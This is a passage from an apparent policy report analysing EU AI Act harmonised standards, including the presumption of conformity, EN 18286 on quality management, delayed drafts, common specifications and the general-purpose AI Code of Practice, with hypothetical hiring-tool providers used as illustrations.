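It is also unsettled who would pay for the group's copy of a voluntary standard. CEN and CENELEC (2026) welcomed the April judgment as clarifying access to harmonised standards, and stressed that the Court had not ruled on copyright. But the judgment concerned ISO methods that a directive had made compulsory, and the Court required the EU to pay because its legislature had imposed obligations through them. The Commission could argue that a voluntary standard imposes no obligations, so the EU need not pay for it.

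## What does a harmonised standard do for a provider under the EU AI Act?

A provider that follows a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal gains a presumption of conformity, but only for the legal requirements the standard covers. The Commission cited the first such standard under the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, on 14 October 2026. That standard, EN 18286:2026, covers how a provider manages quality, so following all of it does not guarantee that a provider's hiring tool ranks people well.

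### From legal requirement to citation

The AI Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, which include hiring tools and some safety components of products. Most are in Chapter III, Section 2, where Articles 9 to 15 cover risk management, data, technical documentation, logging, information for users, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. These requirements are broad. For example, Article 14 requires that people can oversee a system effectively, but does not specify how long a recruiter should spend checking each ranking of candidates.

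The Commission sends the European standards bodies a request to write the detail. It made its first request on AI in 2023, before the EU had adopted the Act, and replaced it in 2025. In its FAQ on AI standards, the Commission lists ten subjects it asked CEN and CENELEC to cover, including dataset quality, human oversight, accuracy and quality management.

JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, drafts the standards. Its experts join through their national standards bodies. According to the European Commission's reply to the European Ombudsman, seven Commission officials also attend. They explain the Act and point out problems early, but they do not vote or write the text. CEN and CENELEC must report to the Commission every six months, partly on whether small companies and civil society are taking part.

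Outsiders see little of this. The Ombudsman's inquiry began with a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes. The Commission replied that it did not have the affiliations because the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. It also cited a questionnaire in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. That does not fully answer the complaint, which also asked that consultants name the clients they represent. In November 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more openness (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The Commission had already proposed in October to reform the wider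 standards system, though EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) describes the aims as speed and a bigger role for smaller companies.

When a standard is finished, the Commission reviews it against the Act and the request. Its checklist includes whether the tests are reproducible and whether the wording leaves room for arbitrary choices. About a dozen officials tried this review on all the AI drafts in February 2025 and found problems with how detailed the requirements were and how the standards fitted together. The Commission can refuse to cite a standard but cannot rewrite its technical content.

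If the review is favourable, the Commission adopts a decision and publishes the standard's reference in the Official Journal. CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, and Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, dates its legal effect to 14 October, when Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274 appeared in the Official Journal. A provider that followed the standard in August may have had a good quality management system, but it could not yet rely on the presumption of conformity.

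### What authorities must presume

Under Article 40(1), which RGPD's *Article 40 Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables* reprints, high-risk AI systems that conform to a cited standard "shall be presumed to be in conformity" with the requirements in Section 2, "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements". (The article has a parallel rule for general-purpose AI models.)

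A harmonised standard gives a provider a presumption of conformity only for the requirements the standard covers. Article 14 requires, among other things, that the people overseeing a system be able to stop it and to stay aware of the human tendency to trust a machine too much. Suppose a cited standard gives detailed rules for a stop button but doesn't address over-reliance. A provider that follows it has a presumption for the stop button. If an authority asks about over-reliance, the provider has to produce its own evidence, just as it would if the standard did not exist.

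Article 40(1) also applies to "parts" of standards, so a provider that follows only some clauses still has a presumption of conformity for the requirements those clauses cover.

Manufacturers who rely on cited standards are presumed to comply. The Commission's FAQ describes this presumption as a shift in the burden of proof, which leaves authorities "to disprove conformity". The Commission overstated the effect when it told the Ombudsman that these manufacturers are "automatically deemed compliant", because that suggests nobody can prove otherwise.

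An authority might start by checking whether the provider followed the standard, since otherwise there is no presumption to disprove. If the provider did everything in the standard, the authority needs evidence that the system still falls short of the Act. For instance, it could test the system on recent job applications and find that it misreads foreign diplomas.

The presumption of conformity helps a provider more when the legal requirement is vague, because an authority may find it harder to rebut. Article 15, for example, requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no number. If a cited standard contains a method for deciding what is appropriate, and the provider used it, the authority has to explain why the level that method gives is wrong for that system.

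A harmonised standard can itself have shortcomings. If a member state or the European Parliament files a formal objection to a cited standard, the Commission must decide whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. Under Article 79 of the Act, a national authority that reports a non-compliant system to the Commission and other member states must indicate whether shortcomings in a harmonised standard were the cause. Article 82 also lets authorities demand changes to a system that complies with the Act but still puts people's health, safety or fundamental rights at risk. The presumption of conformity does not protect a provider in that case, because the authority does not need to dispute conformity.

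### What EN 18286 covers

EN 18286 sets requirements for a provider's quality management system, much as ISO 13485 does for makers of medical devices. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a standard for organisations that provide AI systems in any sector and as part of a larger set.

The corresponding legal duty is in Article 17 of the Act, which lists thirteen things a provider's quality management system must include and requires the provider to write them all down. Among them are a strategy for complying with the Act, procedures for testing the AI system before and after development, a way to report serious incidents, and a record of who in the company is responsible for what.

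The Commission decided that ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI work that many companies had already adopted, was unsuitable for Article 17 because its aims and its definition of "risk" differ fundamentally from the Act's. ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty, usually on an organisation's objectives, and that effect can be positive. The AI Act defines it as the probability and severity of harm. A company that sells a hiring tool could therefore treat poor sales as a major risk under the ISO definition, but Article 17 requires it to address harm to applicants. A certificate for ISO/IEC 42001 therefore brings no presumption of conformity with the Act, though much of the underlying work can probably be reused.

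Annex ZA is the part of EN 18286 that connects it to the law. Harmonised standards normally end with such an annex, a table that matches provisions of the legislation with clauses of the standard and can show where the match is only partial. The October 2025 draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), already contained one. A provider would do well to read Annex ZA first, because following a clause that the table does not match to any provision of the Act may be good practice but gives no presumption of conformity.

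How far the coverage can extend follows largely from Article 17 and from the way the Commission divided up its request:

- **Covered.** EN 18286 is the standard for the provider's own procedures, such as assigning responsibility, keeping records and dealing with authorities. The Commission also asked for it to include post-market monitoring, which is how a provider tracks its system's performance after sale.
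- **Partly covered.** Article 17 says that the quality management system must include the risk management system required by Article 9, and procedures for managing data. EN 18286 can require a provider to have these and to connect them to its other procedures. The methods for assessing risks and judging datasets belong in separate standards that the Commission requested.
- **Not covered.** Whether a system is accurate, resists cyberattacks or allows effective human oversight is a question about the system. A quality management standard can make a company test for accuracy and file the results, but cannot establish that the results are good enough.

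The FDA's quality regulation has the same limit, but the FDA reviews some devices separately before sale. The AI Act has no such review for most high-risk systems. Until the Commission cites standards for the requirements in Section 2, a provider must work out for itself what those requirements involve.

### Does Article 40(1) reach quality management at all?

EN 18286, the first standard the Commission cited under the Act, was written to support Article 17, but on a literal reading of Article 40(1) it gives no presumption of conformity with that article. Article 40(1) creates a presumption for the requirements in Section 2 of Chapter III, whereas Article 17 is in Section 3, among the obligations of providers. Article 40(1) also refers to AI systems that conform to a standard, but EN 18286 is a standard for organisations.

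The European Commission's own papers give this reading some support. In a recital of its 2025 request, the Commission described the presumption as applying to the requirements in Articles 9 to 15, although it asked for a standard on Article 17 in the same request. Under its review checklist, a standard should set requirements for products and not for a company's competence or resources, which is an odd test for a standard on quality management.

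EU legislators have written a broader rule before. Unlike Article 40(1), the Medical Devices Regulation of 2017 explicitly extends its similar presumption for devices to the system and process requirements that companies must meet, including those on quality management.

However, the Commission's actions suggest that it expected a standard for Article 17 to have a legal benefit. It requested one, rejected ISO/IEC 42001 because it did not fit Article 17, and then cited EN 18286 in a decision on high-risk AI systems. EU courts also often interpret a provision by its purpose, and a judge could point out that quality management and the Section 2 requirements are hard to separate. The quality management system has to contain the Article 9 risk management system, and a provider that assesses its own product checks quality management and the Section 2 requirements in one procedure.

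The text seems to favour the literal reading, and a Commission decision cannot enlarge a presumption that Parliament and the Council enacted. But national authorities will probably act as if EN 18286 carried such a presumption, and few providers would object. The question matters only if an authority penalises a provider under Article 17 and the provider argues in its defence that it followed the standard. If a court then held that there was no presumption, the provider would have to persuade the court that the standard's procedures satisfy Article 17. It would have a good argument, because the Commission had reviewed the standard against that article.

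### Two providers of hiring tools

Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, each sell a tool that ranks job applicants. Alder follows EN 18286 in full. Birch thinks the standard is too heavy for a company its size, so it combines ISO/IEC 42001 with its own procedures. Either company could be based outside the EU, because the Act also covers foreign providers if people in the EU use their systems' output (see the scope provisions in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Employment is one of the high-risk areas listed in Annex III. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the rules for those areas were postponed in 2026 and now apply from 2 December 2027.

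Both companies must prepare technical documentation. Point 7 of Annex IV requires a list of the cited harmonised standards that the provider applied, in full or in part. A provider that applied none must instead give a detailed description of how it met the requirements in Section 2, and list any other standards it used. Birch therefore has to write that description and list ISO/IEC 42001.

Listing EN 18286 mainly saves Alder from having to justify the design of its quality management system from first principles. The standard does not establish that the tool meets Section 2. Read very literally, point 7 of Annex IV would still excuse Alder from describing its solutions, because it applied one harmonised standard, but other points of the annex require details of the data, the testing and the arrangements for human oversight anyway. Where harmonised standards do not cover all the relevant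 requirements, Article 17 also requires the quality management system to set out the other means the provider will use.

Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, providers of hiring systems check their own tools before sale, without an outside assessor (a notified body), whether or not they use harmonised standards. Alder and Birch each verify that their quality management meets Article 17 and that their documentation shows compliance with Section 2. They then sign a declaration of conformity and attach the CE mark. A company that later makes a substantial change to its tool must repeat the assessment, unless it planned and documented the change in the original one.

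The difference appears when something goes wrong. Suppose rejected applicants complain, and a national authority asks both companies for their files because it suspects that neither had a proper procedure for noticing problems after sale. Alder shows that it monitored complaints as EN 18286 requires. If the presumption applies, the authority has to prove either that Alder did not do what it recorded or that Article 17 required more. Birch has to explain why its own procedure was adequate, and the authority can judge the explanation for itself. Birch may well convince the authority, but the process will probably take longer and cost more in legal fees.

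Now suppose the authority tests both tools and finds that they rank women lower than equally qualified men. The complaint is about the data and the system's performance, which EN 18286 does not cover, so Alder is in the same position as Birch. Alder's quality records might even help the authority, for example if they show that an engineer reported the pattern and nobody acted.

The authority can order either company to correct the tool, withdraw it or recall it. It cannot fine Birch for choosing another method, because the Act contains no duty to use the standard. Article 99 allows fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking a provider's obligations, including those on quality management and the Section 2 requirements. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two figures. A group with a turnover of €1 billion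 could face a fine of up to €30 million, and a small company with a turnover of €20 million a fine of up to €600,000.

These limits are the same whether or not the provider follows the standard. Following it could still reduce the fine, since authorities must consider whether the breach was negligent and what technical and organisational measures the provider had taken. The presumption does not remove the ordinary protections of a penalty procedure. Birch must demonstrate conformity when the authority asks, but if the authority wants to fine it, national law on evidence and the right to a fair procedure apply to Birch as much as to Alder.

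### How voluntary is the standard?

Providers may legally demonstrate conformity by other means. The Commission describes harmonised standards as documents that providers "can" use, and a recital of the Act calls compliance with them "a means" of demonstrating conformity. The documentation rules also tell a provider what to write if it applied no harmonised standard, which would make no sense if the standards were mandatory. Birch has this choice in practice, because it goes to market by the same procedure as its competitor. The main drawbacks for Birch are more paperwork and weaker protection in a dispute.

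The choice matters more for the biometric systems in point 1 of Annex III, which include tools for identifying people remotely and for recognising emotions. The original text of Article 43(1) lets their providers use an internal check if they applied harmonised standards or common specifications (the Commission's substitute for missing standards). A provider that "has not applied, or has applied only part of" the harmonised standard must go to a notified body, which examines both the quality management system and the technical documentation. The provider also needs a notified body if neither harmonised standards nor common specifications exist. If the Commission cited a standard with a restriction, the outside assessment covers only the restricted part.

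If a provider of emotion-recognition software disagrees with one clause of a standard on accuracy, Article 40(1) lets it follow the rest and keep a presumption of conformity for the parts it followed. But under Article 43(1), leaving out that one clause is enough to require an assessment by a notified body. Even if the provider's own method is better, it will have to pay for the assessment, wait for an appointment and persuade an assessor who may be more used to the standard. The resulting certificate lasts at most four years before it needs renewal.

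EN 18286, the quality management standard, probably does not let biometric providers avoid assessment by a notified body. Article 43(1) concerns standards that a provider applied to demonstrate compliance with Section 2, while EN 18286 covers Article 17, which is outside that section. These providers need a notified body until suitable standards or common specifications exist for Section 2.

A similar rule applies to products that already have their own EU safety legislation. Some of those laws, such as the one on toys, let a manufacturer avoid outside assessment if it has applied all the relevant harmonised standards. If a toy contains a high-risk AI system, Article 43(3) lets the manufacturer avoid outside assessment only if it has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the Section 2 requirements.

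None of this makes a standard compulsory in the way the ISO test was for cigarette makers. A biometric company can reject the standard, go through the outside assessment and sell its product lawfully. For these systems, "voluntary" is accurate but somewhat misleading, because the law attaches a cost to rejecting the standard that a small company might not be able to afford.

Market pressure could push in the same direction, though the evidence is still thin. On 23 July 2026 the British standards body, BSI, published its edition of EN 18286, and its *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026) advertised the standard as "providing presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act". The standard could not give anyone a presumption until it was cited in the Official Journal nearly three months later. The phrase also suggests that the standard covers the whole Act.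 Employers who read such claims may ask for EN 18286 in their contracts, and Birch could then lose customers without ever having trouble with a regulator. But an advertisement shows only what a seller hopes customers will want, and buyers have had little time to form habits.

Better evidence comes from the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act. In explaining the amendment, it gives the late arrival of standards as one reason why the burden on companies was "heavier than expected". The delay to these optional standards would have mattered less if providers could easily show compliance by other means. The legislature evidently assumed that many companies would depend on them. This fits Kanevskaia's argument that harmonised standards are voluntary mostly in name, at least for companies without the staff to interpret the Act themselves.

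A large developer with its own lawyers and test laboratories might instead prefer its own methods where a standard is slow or crude. At present, a developer of hiring tools can make that choice without facing a stricter assessment procedure. Under Article 43(6), the Commission can extend outside assessment to hiring and the other Annex III areas, taking into account how well internal checks work and whether there are enough notified bodies. If it did so and kept the exemption for providers that apply harmonised standards, Birch would have to choose between applying those standards and paying for outside assessment, as makers of biometric systems do now.

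## Are the AI Act's standards complete and precise enough to rely on?

The AI Act's standards are not yet complete or precise enough to rely on. In late 2026, a provider of high-risk AI systems can follow only one cited standard, EN 18286 on quality management. The standards on risk, data, cybersecurity and most other subjects are still drafts. The draft on risk management requires a provider to decide what level of risk is acceptable, but does not set a level. A provider that follows it will know what work to do and what records to keep, but may still not know whether its system is good enough.

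### Two missed deadlines

The Commission first asked CEN and CENELEC for the standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. They missed it, and in June 2025 the Commission updated the request and extended the deadline to August, which they also missed, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026.

Part of the delay came from disagreement about what to write. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research service, reported that experts had often struggled to agree on new projects and their scope. Working jointly with ISO and IEC looked quicker, but the experts' committee, JTC 21, declined to develop the standards on risk management and trustworthiness that way because of the "specificities of the European context", according to the *AI standardisation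 Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024), which the European Trade Union Confederation helps to produce.

In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted measures to speed up the standards, which CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes as exceptional and temporary. A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts. Each draft would then go to enquiry, when national standards bodies and the public comment on it. If the result was positive, CEN and CENELEC would skip the formal vote that normally follows. They aimed to have the standards available by the end of 2026.

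Skipping the vote means that comments from the enquiry wait for the next version, which the committee will start preparing as soon as it has published the first. A provider could therefore build its procedures around an edition whose faults reviewers had already pointed out. The Commission would have to review and cite the corrected edition separately.

### What exists in late 2026

EN 18286 was the only finished standard in October 2026, and the others were still in development. The table lists the main standards; "pr" marks a draft.

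| Subject | Draft | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | prEN 18228 | Enquiry began in May 2026; still a draft in October |
| Datasets (Article 10) | prEN 18284, with prEN 18283 on bias | In development |
| Logging (Article 12) | prEN 18229-1 | Enquiry began in May 2026 |
| Transparency and human oversight (Articles 13 and 14) | prEN 18229-2 and prEN 18229-3 | In development |
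| Accuracy and robustness (Article 15) | prEN 18281, on computer vision only | In development |
| Cybersecurity (Article 15) | prEN 18282 | Enquiry began in May 2026 |
| Conformity assessment (Article 43) | prEN 18285 | In development |

The standards seem weakest on accuracy and robustness. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a July data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities, lists the committee's major projects, none of which is a general standard on either subject. An international standard on evaluating language software is under development, but a company that ranks CVs has no finished standard to follow.

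The cybersecurity draft was due to go to enquiry by 27 August 2025 but did not go until 7 May 2026, according to the project record for CEN's *prEN 18282* (2026). Serbia's consultation on the logging draft ran until 27 July, according to ISS's *naSRPS EN 18229-1:2026* (2026). In *Two standards, one architecture*, Smith (2026) noted in June that a separate international standard on logging had reached its final draft, but neither text was finished. DIN, Germany's standards body, still lists risk management as a project in *AI Risk Management* (2026), with a German-English draft dated October.

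The drafts also depend on one another. The May draft on risk management relies for some of its requirements on prEN 18229-1, which it lists as "Logging, transparency and human oversight". By July, prEN 18229-1 covered only logging, and the other two subjects had their own drafts. Unless the committee corrects the reference, providers will not be sure which documents they have to follow.

EN 18286 is the only guide to how long the remaining steps take. Its enquiry began in autumn 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted it in July 2026, and the Commission cited it in October, about a year after the enquiry began. At that pace, the Commission would cite the risk management standard in about May 2027. One standard is thin evidence, though, and quality management was probably one of the easier subjects, since companies have used general standards for it for decades.

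A company that wants to prepare early can buy the drafts that have reached enquiry. It is less likely to see the others, because JTC 21's ongoing projects are subject to confidentiality requirements, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). For general-purpose AI models, there are no standards to wait for yet, because the Commission had not requested any by October 2026.

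### How the delay changed the law

The AI Act's duties for hiring tools and other high-risk uses listed in Annex III were due to start on 2 August 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and Council gave late standards as one reason for the postponements, along with late guidance and the slow appointment of national authorities.

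In November 2025, the Commission proposed linking the dates to the standards. The duties for Annex III systems would have started six months after the Commission confirmed that adequate support, such as standards, was available, and those for regulated products twelve months after. They would have started no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively.

The final text dropped the link and kept only those dates, so the duties start then whether or not any standard exists. The proposal's time limits would also have applied without any standards, so the change only removes the chance of an earlier start. Companies now get the longest delay the Commission had suggested, however quickly the committee works. Under the proposal, if the standards had been ready by January 2027, the duties for hiring tools could have started that summer.

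A good argument for fixed dates is that companies that sell AI systems help to write the standards, so tying the dates to the standards would have given them some influence over when the law began to apply to them. A recital of the regulation says that the Commission should have supporting measures in place "in due time", but recitals explain a law and do not create conditions for applying it, so a provider could not refuse to comply in December 2027 because the Commission was late.

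Some systems will be exempt for longer. If Alder, the invented provider of a hiring tool, puts it on the market in November 2027, the high-risk rules will apply to the tool only if Alder significantly changes its design after 2 December. Further copies of the same model are also exempt. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. The exemption may not last long for software that a company redesigns every year, but it gives companies a reason to launch before the deadline.

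The regulation also created more work for the standards bodies, because the Commission must now request standards that help companies comply with both the AI Act and the product legislation that applies to them. These are supposed to build on the AI Act's standards, most of which do not exist yet. For machinery, which the regulation largely moved out of the AI Act, companies may use the AI Act's standards to gain a presumption of conformity with machinery law until standards for that purpose exist.

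There is doubt about whether EN 18286 carries a presumption of conformity at all, but a provider could cite the new rule on joint standards as a sign that the legislature thought standards could give one for quality management. The rule refers to a "presumption of conformity with the requirements or obligations" in Sections 2 and 3 of Chapter III, and the article on quality management is in Section 3. However, the rule concerns future standards and leaves Article 40(1) unchanged.

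### If a standard is late or faulty

The Commission can fill a gap itself. Article 41 of the AI Act lets it adopt common specifications, which are technical rules that it writes without a standards body, for the requirements in Section 2. It must first have requested a harmonised standard, and at least one of these things must have gone wrong:

- no standards body accepted the request;
- the standard missed its deadline;
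- the standard does not deal adequately with fundamental rights;
- the standard does not comply with the request.

A further condition is that the Official Journal does not already cite a standard covering the requirements and the Commission does not expect to cite one within a reasonable period. The missed deadlines of 2025 clearly meet the earlier condition that something has gone wrong. But drafts on risk management and cybersecurity are already out for comment, so the Commission would find it hard to claim that no standard on those subjects was coming. It might have a better case on accuracy. The Commission does not seem to have adopted any common specifications under the Act so far, and the regulation of July 2026 also mentions their "delayed availability".

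A provider that follows a common specification gains the same presumption of conformity as it would from a harmonised standard, but departing from a common specification is harder. Birch, Alder's competitor, can ignore a harmonised standard and show that it meets the Act in another way. If it ignored a common specification, Article 41(5) would require it to "duly justify" that its technical solutions meet the legal requirements to a level "at least equivalent", apparently to that of the specification. Birch could still choose its own method, but it would have to compare that method with the Commission's. A common specification therefore constrains providers more than an ordinary presumption does, though less than a mandatory reference would.

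Once the Commission cites a harmonised standard, it must repeal any common specification on the same subject, or the part that overlaps. A company that had followed the specification would then have to check whether it also met the standard.

The wider reform proposed in October 2026 would set firmer deadlines for standards and clarify when the Commission may use common specifications across EU product law. It aims to cut the average time for writing a standard from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026), but four years would still be a long time in AI.

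The Commission can cite a flawed standard with a restriction. Suppose a standard on logging is sound except for a clause that lets providers delete records after a week. The Commission could cite the standard without that clause. A provider that followed the whole standard would then have no presumption of conformity for how long it kept its records, and would need to justify that period itself.

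Article 11 of Regulation 1025/2012 lets a member state or the European Parliament file a formal objection to a standard, even before the Commission cites it. The objector must explain its reasons in detail, and the Commission consults experts or the responsible committee before it decides. The Commission can also ask the standards body to revise the standard. Companies and campaign groups have no right to file a formal objection, so they must persuade a government or the Parliament to file one.

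Restrictions and objections can keep a bad clause from gaining legal effect, but they leave the set of standards less complete until a common specification or a better standard fills the gap.

### What a provider owes when there is no standard

A provider must meet all of the Act's requirements, and none of the duties in Articles 9 to 15 depends on a standard. Authorities may enforce those duties from the day they apply. If the standard on datasets remains a draft in December 2027, Alder must still show that its training data are relevant and sufficiently representative, using a method it can defend.

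Under Article 8, providers must take into account the "generally acknowledged state of the art" when meeting the requirements. Alder could cite this to support relying on published research, an ISO standard or the latest European draft. None of these gives it a presumption of conformity, and the risk management draft carries a warning that nobody may refer to it as a European Standard. But if Alder had followed a draft that most experts in the field supported, an authority might find it hard to call the company careless.

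The Commission must also publish guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15, which could help but would not create a presumption of conformity either. Small and medium-sized companies may use a simplified form for their technical documentation, and those without partner or linked companies may also simplify parts of their quality management. Their AI systems must still meet the same requirements.

### A limit or a procedure

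Suppose two standards deal with bias in hiring tools. The first says: "The share of women shortlisted shall be no more than four percentage points below the share of men, measured on the test set in Annex A." The second says: "The provider shall set a maximum acceptable difference between groups, document its reasons, test the system against it and correct the system if it fails." (Both clauses are invented, and so is the figure.)

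A provider can check the first in an afternoon and get a yes or no. The second requires much more work and leaves the provider to decide the central question. If two companies followed it faithfully, one could settle on two points and the other on ten.

The risk management draft resembles the second clause. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) requires a provider to set objective criteria for deciding which risks it can accept, but the draft names no acceptable level. Alder would first adopt a policy for setting its criteria. It would then identify hazards, such as the tool marking down people with career breaks, and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. Alder would have to reduce any risk that exceeded its own criteria, test whether the measure worked and judge the remaining risk.

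The draft gives some guidance on choosing the criteria. Clause 4.4 sets requirements for the process, and the provider must consider the state of the art. But the annexes on fundamental rights and on evidence for the criteria are "informative", meaning a provider can claim conformity without following them.

This openness starts with the Act. Article 9 requires the remaining risk to be "judged to be acceptable" without setting a level, and requires testing against metrics and thresholds defined in advance and suited to the system's purpose. If CEN and CENELEC had set a number for every kind of high-risk system, they would have made a political choice that the legislature left open.

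### Why the existing international standards did not fit

In 2024, the Joint Research Centre (JRC) complained that the procedures in the existing ISO/IEC standards were wrong for the AI Act, though it did not object to procedures as such. Like ISO's definition of risk, the standards focus on an organisation's objectives rather than on harm to people. They also deal with how an organisation runs, whereas the JRC wanted standards for examining the product throughout its life, from the first design to updates after sale.

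A more practical problem was that many documents contain only guidance, which cannot support a presumption of conformity because it sets no definite requirements to conform to. Existing international standards also did not cover many modern systems, including generative AI. The committee has since had two years to address these gaps, but AI has also changed in that time.

Although ISO/IEC 42001 has different aims from the AI Act, the JRC thought some of its technical and organisational clauses were worth borrowing. CEN-CENELEC's 2025 draft of EN 18286 reflects a similar view and has an annex showing how its clauses correspond to those of ISO/IEC 42001. A company already certified to ISO/IEC 42001 can use such an annex to see which of its procedures it can keep.

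JRC accepted that a standard might not be able to set accuracy levels for every high-risk system. It wanted standards to state the criteria providers must use to choose their metrics and thresholds, and the evidence they need to show that the choice is suitable. That would be more demanding than the invented bias clause, because Alder could not justify a ten-point gap just by writing down a reason.

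### Getting stable evidence from an unstable system

Even a standard with a numerical limit needs a test that gives roughly the same result each time, which is difficult with AI systems. Bisconti and Galisai (2026) note in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* that the same model can give different outputs for the same input. Engineers can prevent this by fixing the random seed and the software versions, but the test results may then not reflect how the system behaves with real users.

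They propose measuring whether the properties that matter stay stable, instead of requiring identical outputs. A laboratory would first take a baseline measurement with all conditions fixed, then vary the conditions in a controlled way and report how much the results changed, with confidence intervals. Providers would supply a test environment so that outsiders could repeat the work.

For example, suppose the baseline test shows Alder's tool shortlisting 30 percent of men and 27 percent of women, a gap of three points. Over 20 more runs, the gap stays between two and four points. When the testers put the same CVs into a different layout, it grows to nine. A requirement for identical outputs would fail almost any system of this kind, and reporting only the three-point gap would hide the problem with layouts. The range of results shows that the first figure is repeatable but doesn't hold when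 the layout changes.

Someone still has to decide whether nine points is too much. Bisconti and Galisai argue that general standards cannot set this limit, because an error rate that is tolerable in content moderation may be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. They propose setting limits in additional standards for each sector, but have not tested this on real products. The proposal also suits some sectors better than others. Medicine and rail have established safety standards to which limits could be added. Hiring has discrimination law but no comparable product standards, so Alder may well still have to decide the limit for its own tool.

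### Can an auditor check a procedure?

Yes, and the case for this approach is stronger than it first appears, because an auditor can check whether Alder set its threshold before it saw the test results, whether each hazard it identified led to a control and a test, and whether it tested the version it sells. Bisconti and Galisai would also require providers to define in advance which changes trigger a new evaluation, so an auditor could check whether a retrained model was tested again.

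A procedure also goes out of date more slowly than a numerical limit. A limit that seemed ambitious when a committee started work could be trivial to meet by the time the Commission cited the standard. A product can also pass a fixed test and still do much worse in real use, as the cigarette case showed. Medical device makers already work with ISO 14971, which also requires them to set criteria for acceptable risk without specifying the levels, and their industry has not found this unworkable.

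The comparison with medical devices is limited because many devices need an outside assessment before sale, so someone other than the manufacturer reviews the criteria it chose, while providers of hiring tools assess themselves. If Alder decides that a nine-point gap is acceptable and documents that decision properly, probably nobody outside the company will question it until rejected applicants complain. The authority could then argue that Alder's criteria do not satisfy Article 9, but the standard would contain no figure for it to cite, and it would have to overcome whatever presumption the standard gave.

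## Does the EU code of practice bind developers of general-purpose models?

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is not legally binding, even on the companies that signed it. It covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform many kinds of task and have their own rules in the AI Act. Signing and following the code gives a provider a recognised way to show that it meets those rules. The Commission can fine the provider for breaking the Act, but not for breaking the code alone. The code still matters to providers that refuse to sign, because the Commission suggests that they compare their own measures with it.

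### Where the code came from

The Commission published the code on 10 July 2025. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, had appointed thirteen independent experts to lead the drafting. The Commission counted more than 1,400 participants from companies, universities, civil society, rightsholders and national governments. CEN and CENELEC did not write the code, so it is not a harmonised standard.

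The code has three chapters. Those on transparency and copyright match Article 53 of the Act, which requires all providers of general-purpose models to document their models and have a copyright policy, with some exemptions for open-source models. The chapter on safety and security matches Article 55, which applies only to models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risks from the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model is this capable if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

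Article 56 of the Act directs the AI Office to encourage codes of practice and requires an official assessment of whether they are adequate. The Commission issued a favourable opinion on 1 August 2025, as CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports. The code's legal effect comes from Articles 53(4) and 55(2), which let providers rely on it to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published. Providers that follow neither the code nor a standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses.

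### What a signature changes

Two hypothetical developers, Cedar and Elm, have models that carry systemic risk. Even if only Cedar signs the whole code, both must assess and reduce their models' risks under Article 55.

If the AI Office asks how Cedar does this, Cedar can show that it carried out the code's measures. In its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission promises to focus its enforcement on whether signatories adhere to the code.

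Elm has to report its own measures and argue that they are adequate. The European Commission (2025) suggests doing this through a "gap analysis" that compares them with the code's measures. It also warns that companies like Elm may receive more requests for information and model access, because the AI Office will know less about how they comply. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, so Elm could present its case in another form. But Elm has to persuade the Commission, so it would probably be unwise to leave out the comparison.

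The code does not give Cedar the presumption of conformity that a cited harmonised standard would. Some academic papers wrongly attribute such a presumption to the code, including *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026). The Commission's guidelines and Article 53(4) expressly contrast the code with harmonised standards.

Cedar can offer its adherence to the code only as evidence, and the Commission can find that evidence insufficient. The code's objectives, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, state that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

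The difference between the code and a harmonised standard may matter little in routine supervision. Even in a dispute, the Commission would find it awkward to call the code adequate and then argue that a company following all of it had broken the Act. The code is meant to be temporary, but without a request for harmonised standards on general-purpose models, providers will probably rely on it for years.

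A signature covers only the version the company signed, so in this respect signing resembles a static reference. The AI Office will review the code at least every two years and, according to the European Commission, will invite signatories to sign any updated text. Signatories can also withdraw at any time, but they would then have to demonstrate compliance by other means, as Elm does.

### Who signed and who refused

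In September 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Kroet (2025) had reported 26 companies among the first to sign in August 2025. An earlier version of the list included the company Accexible, which the later version omits without giving a reason.

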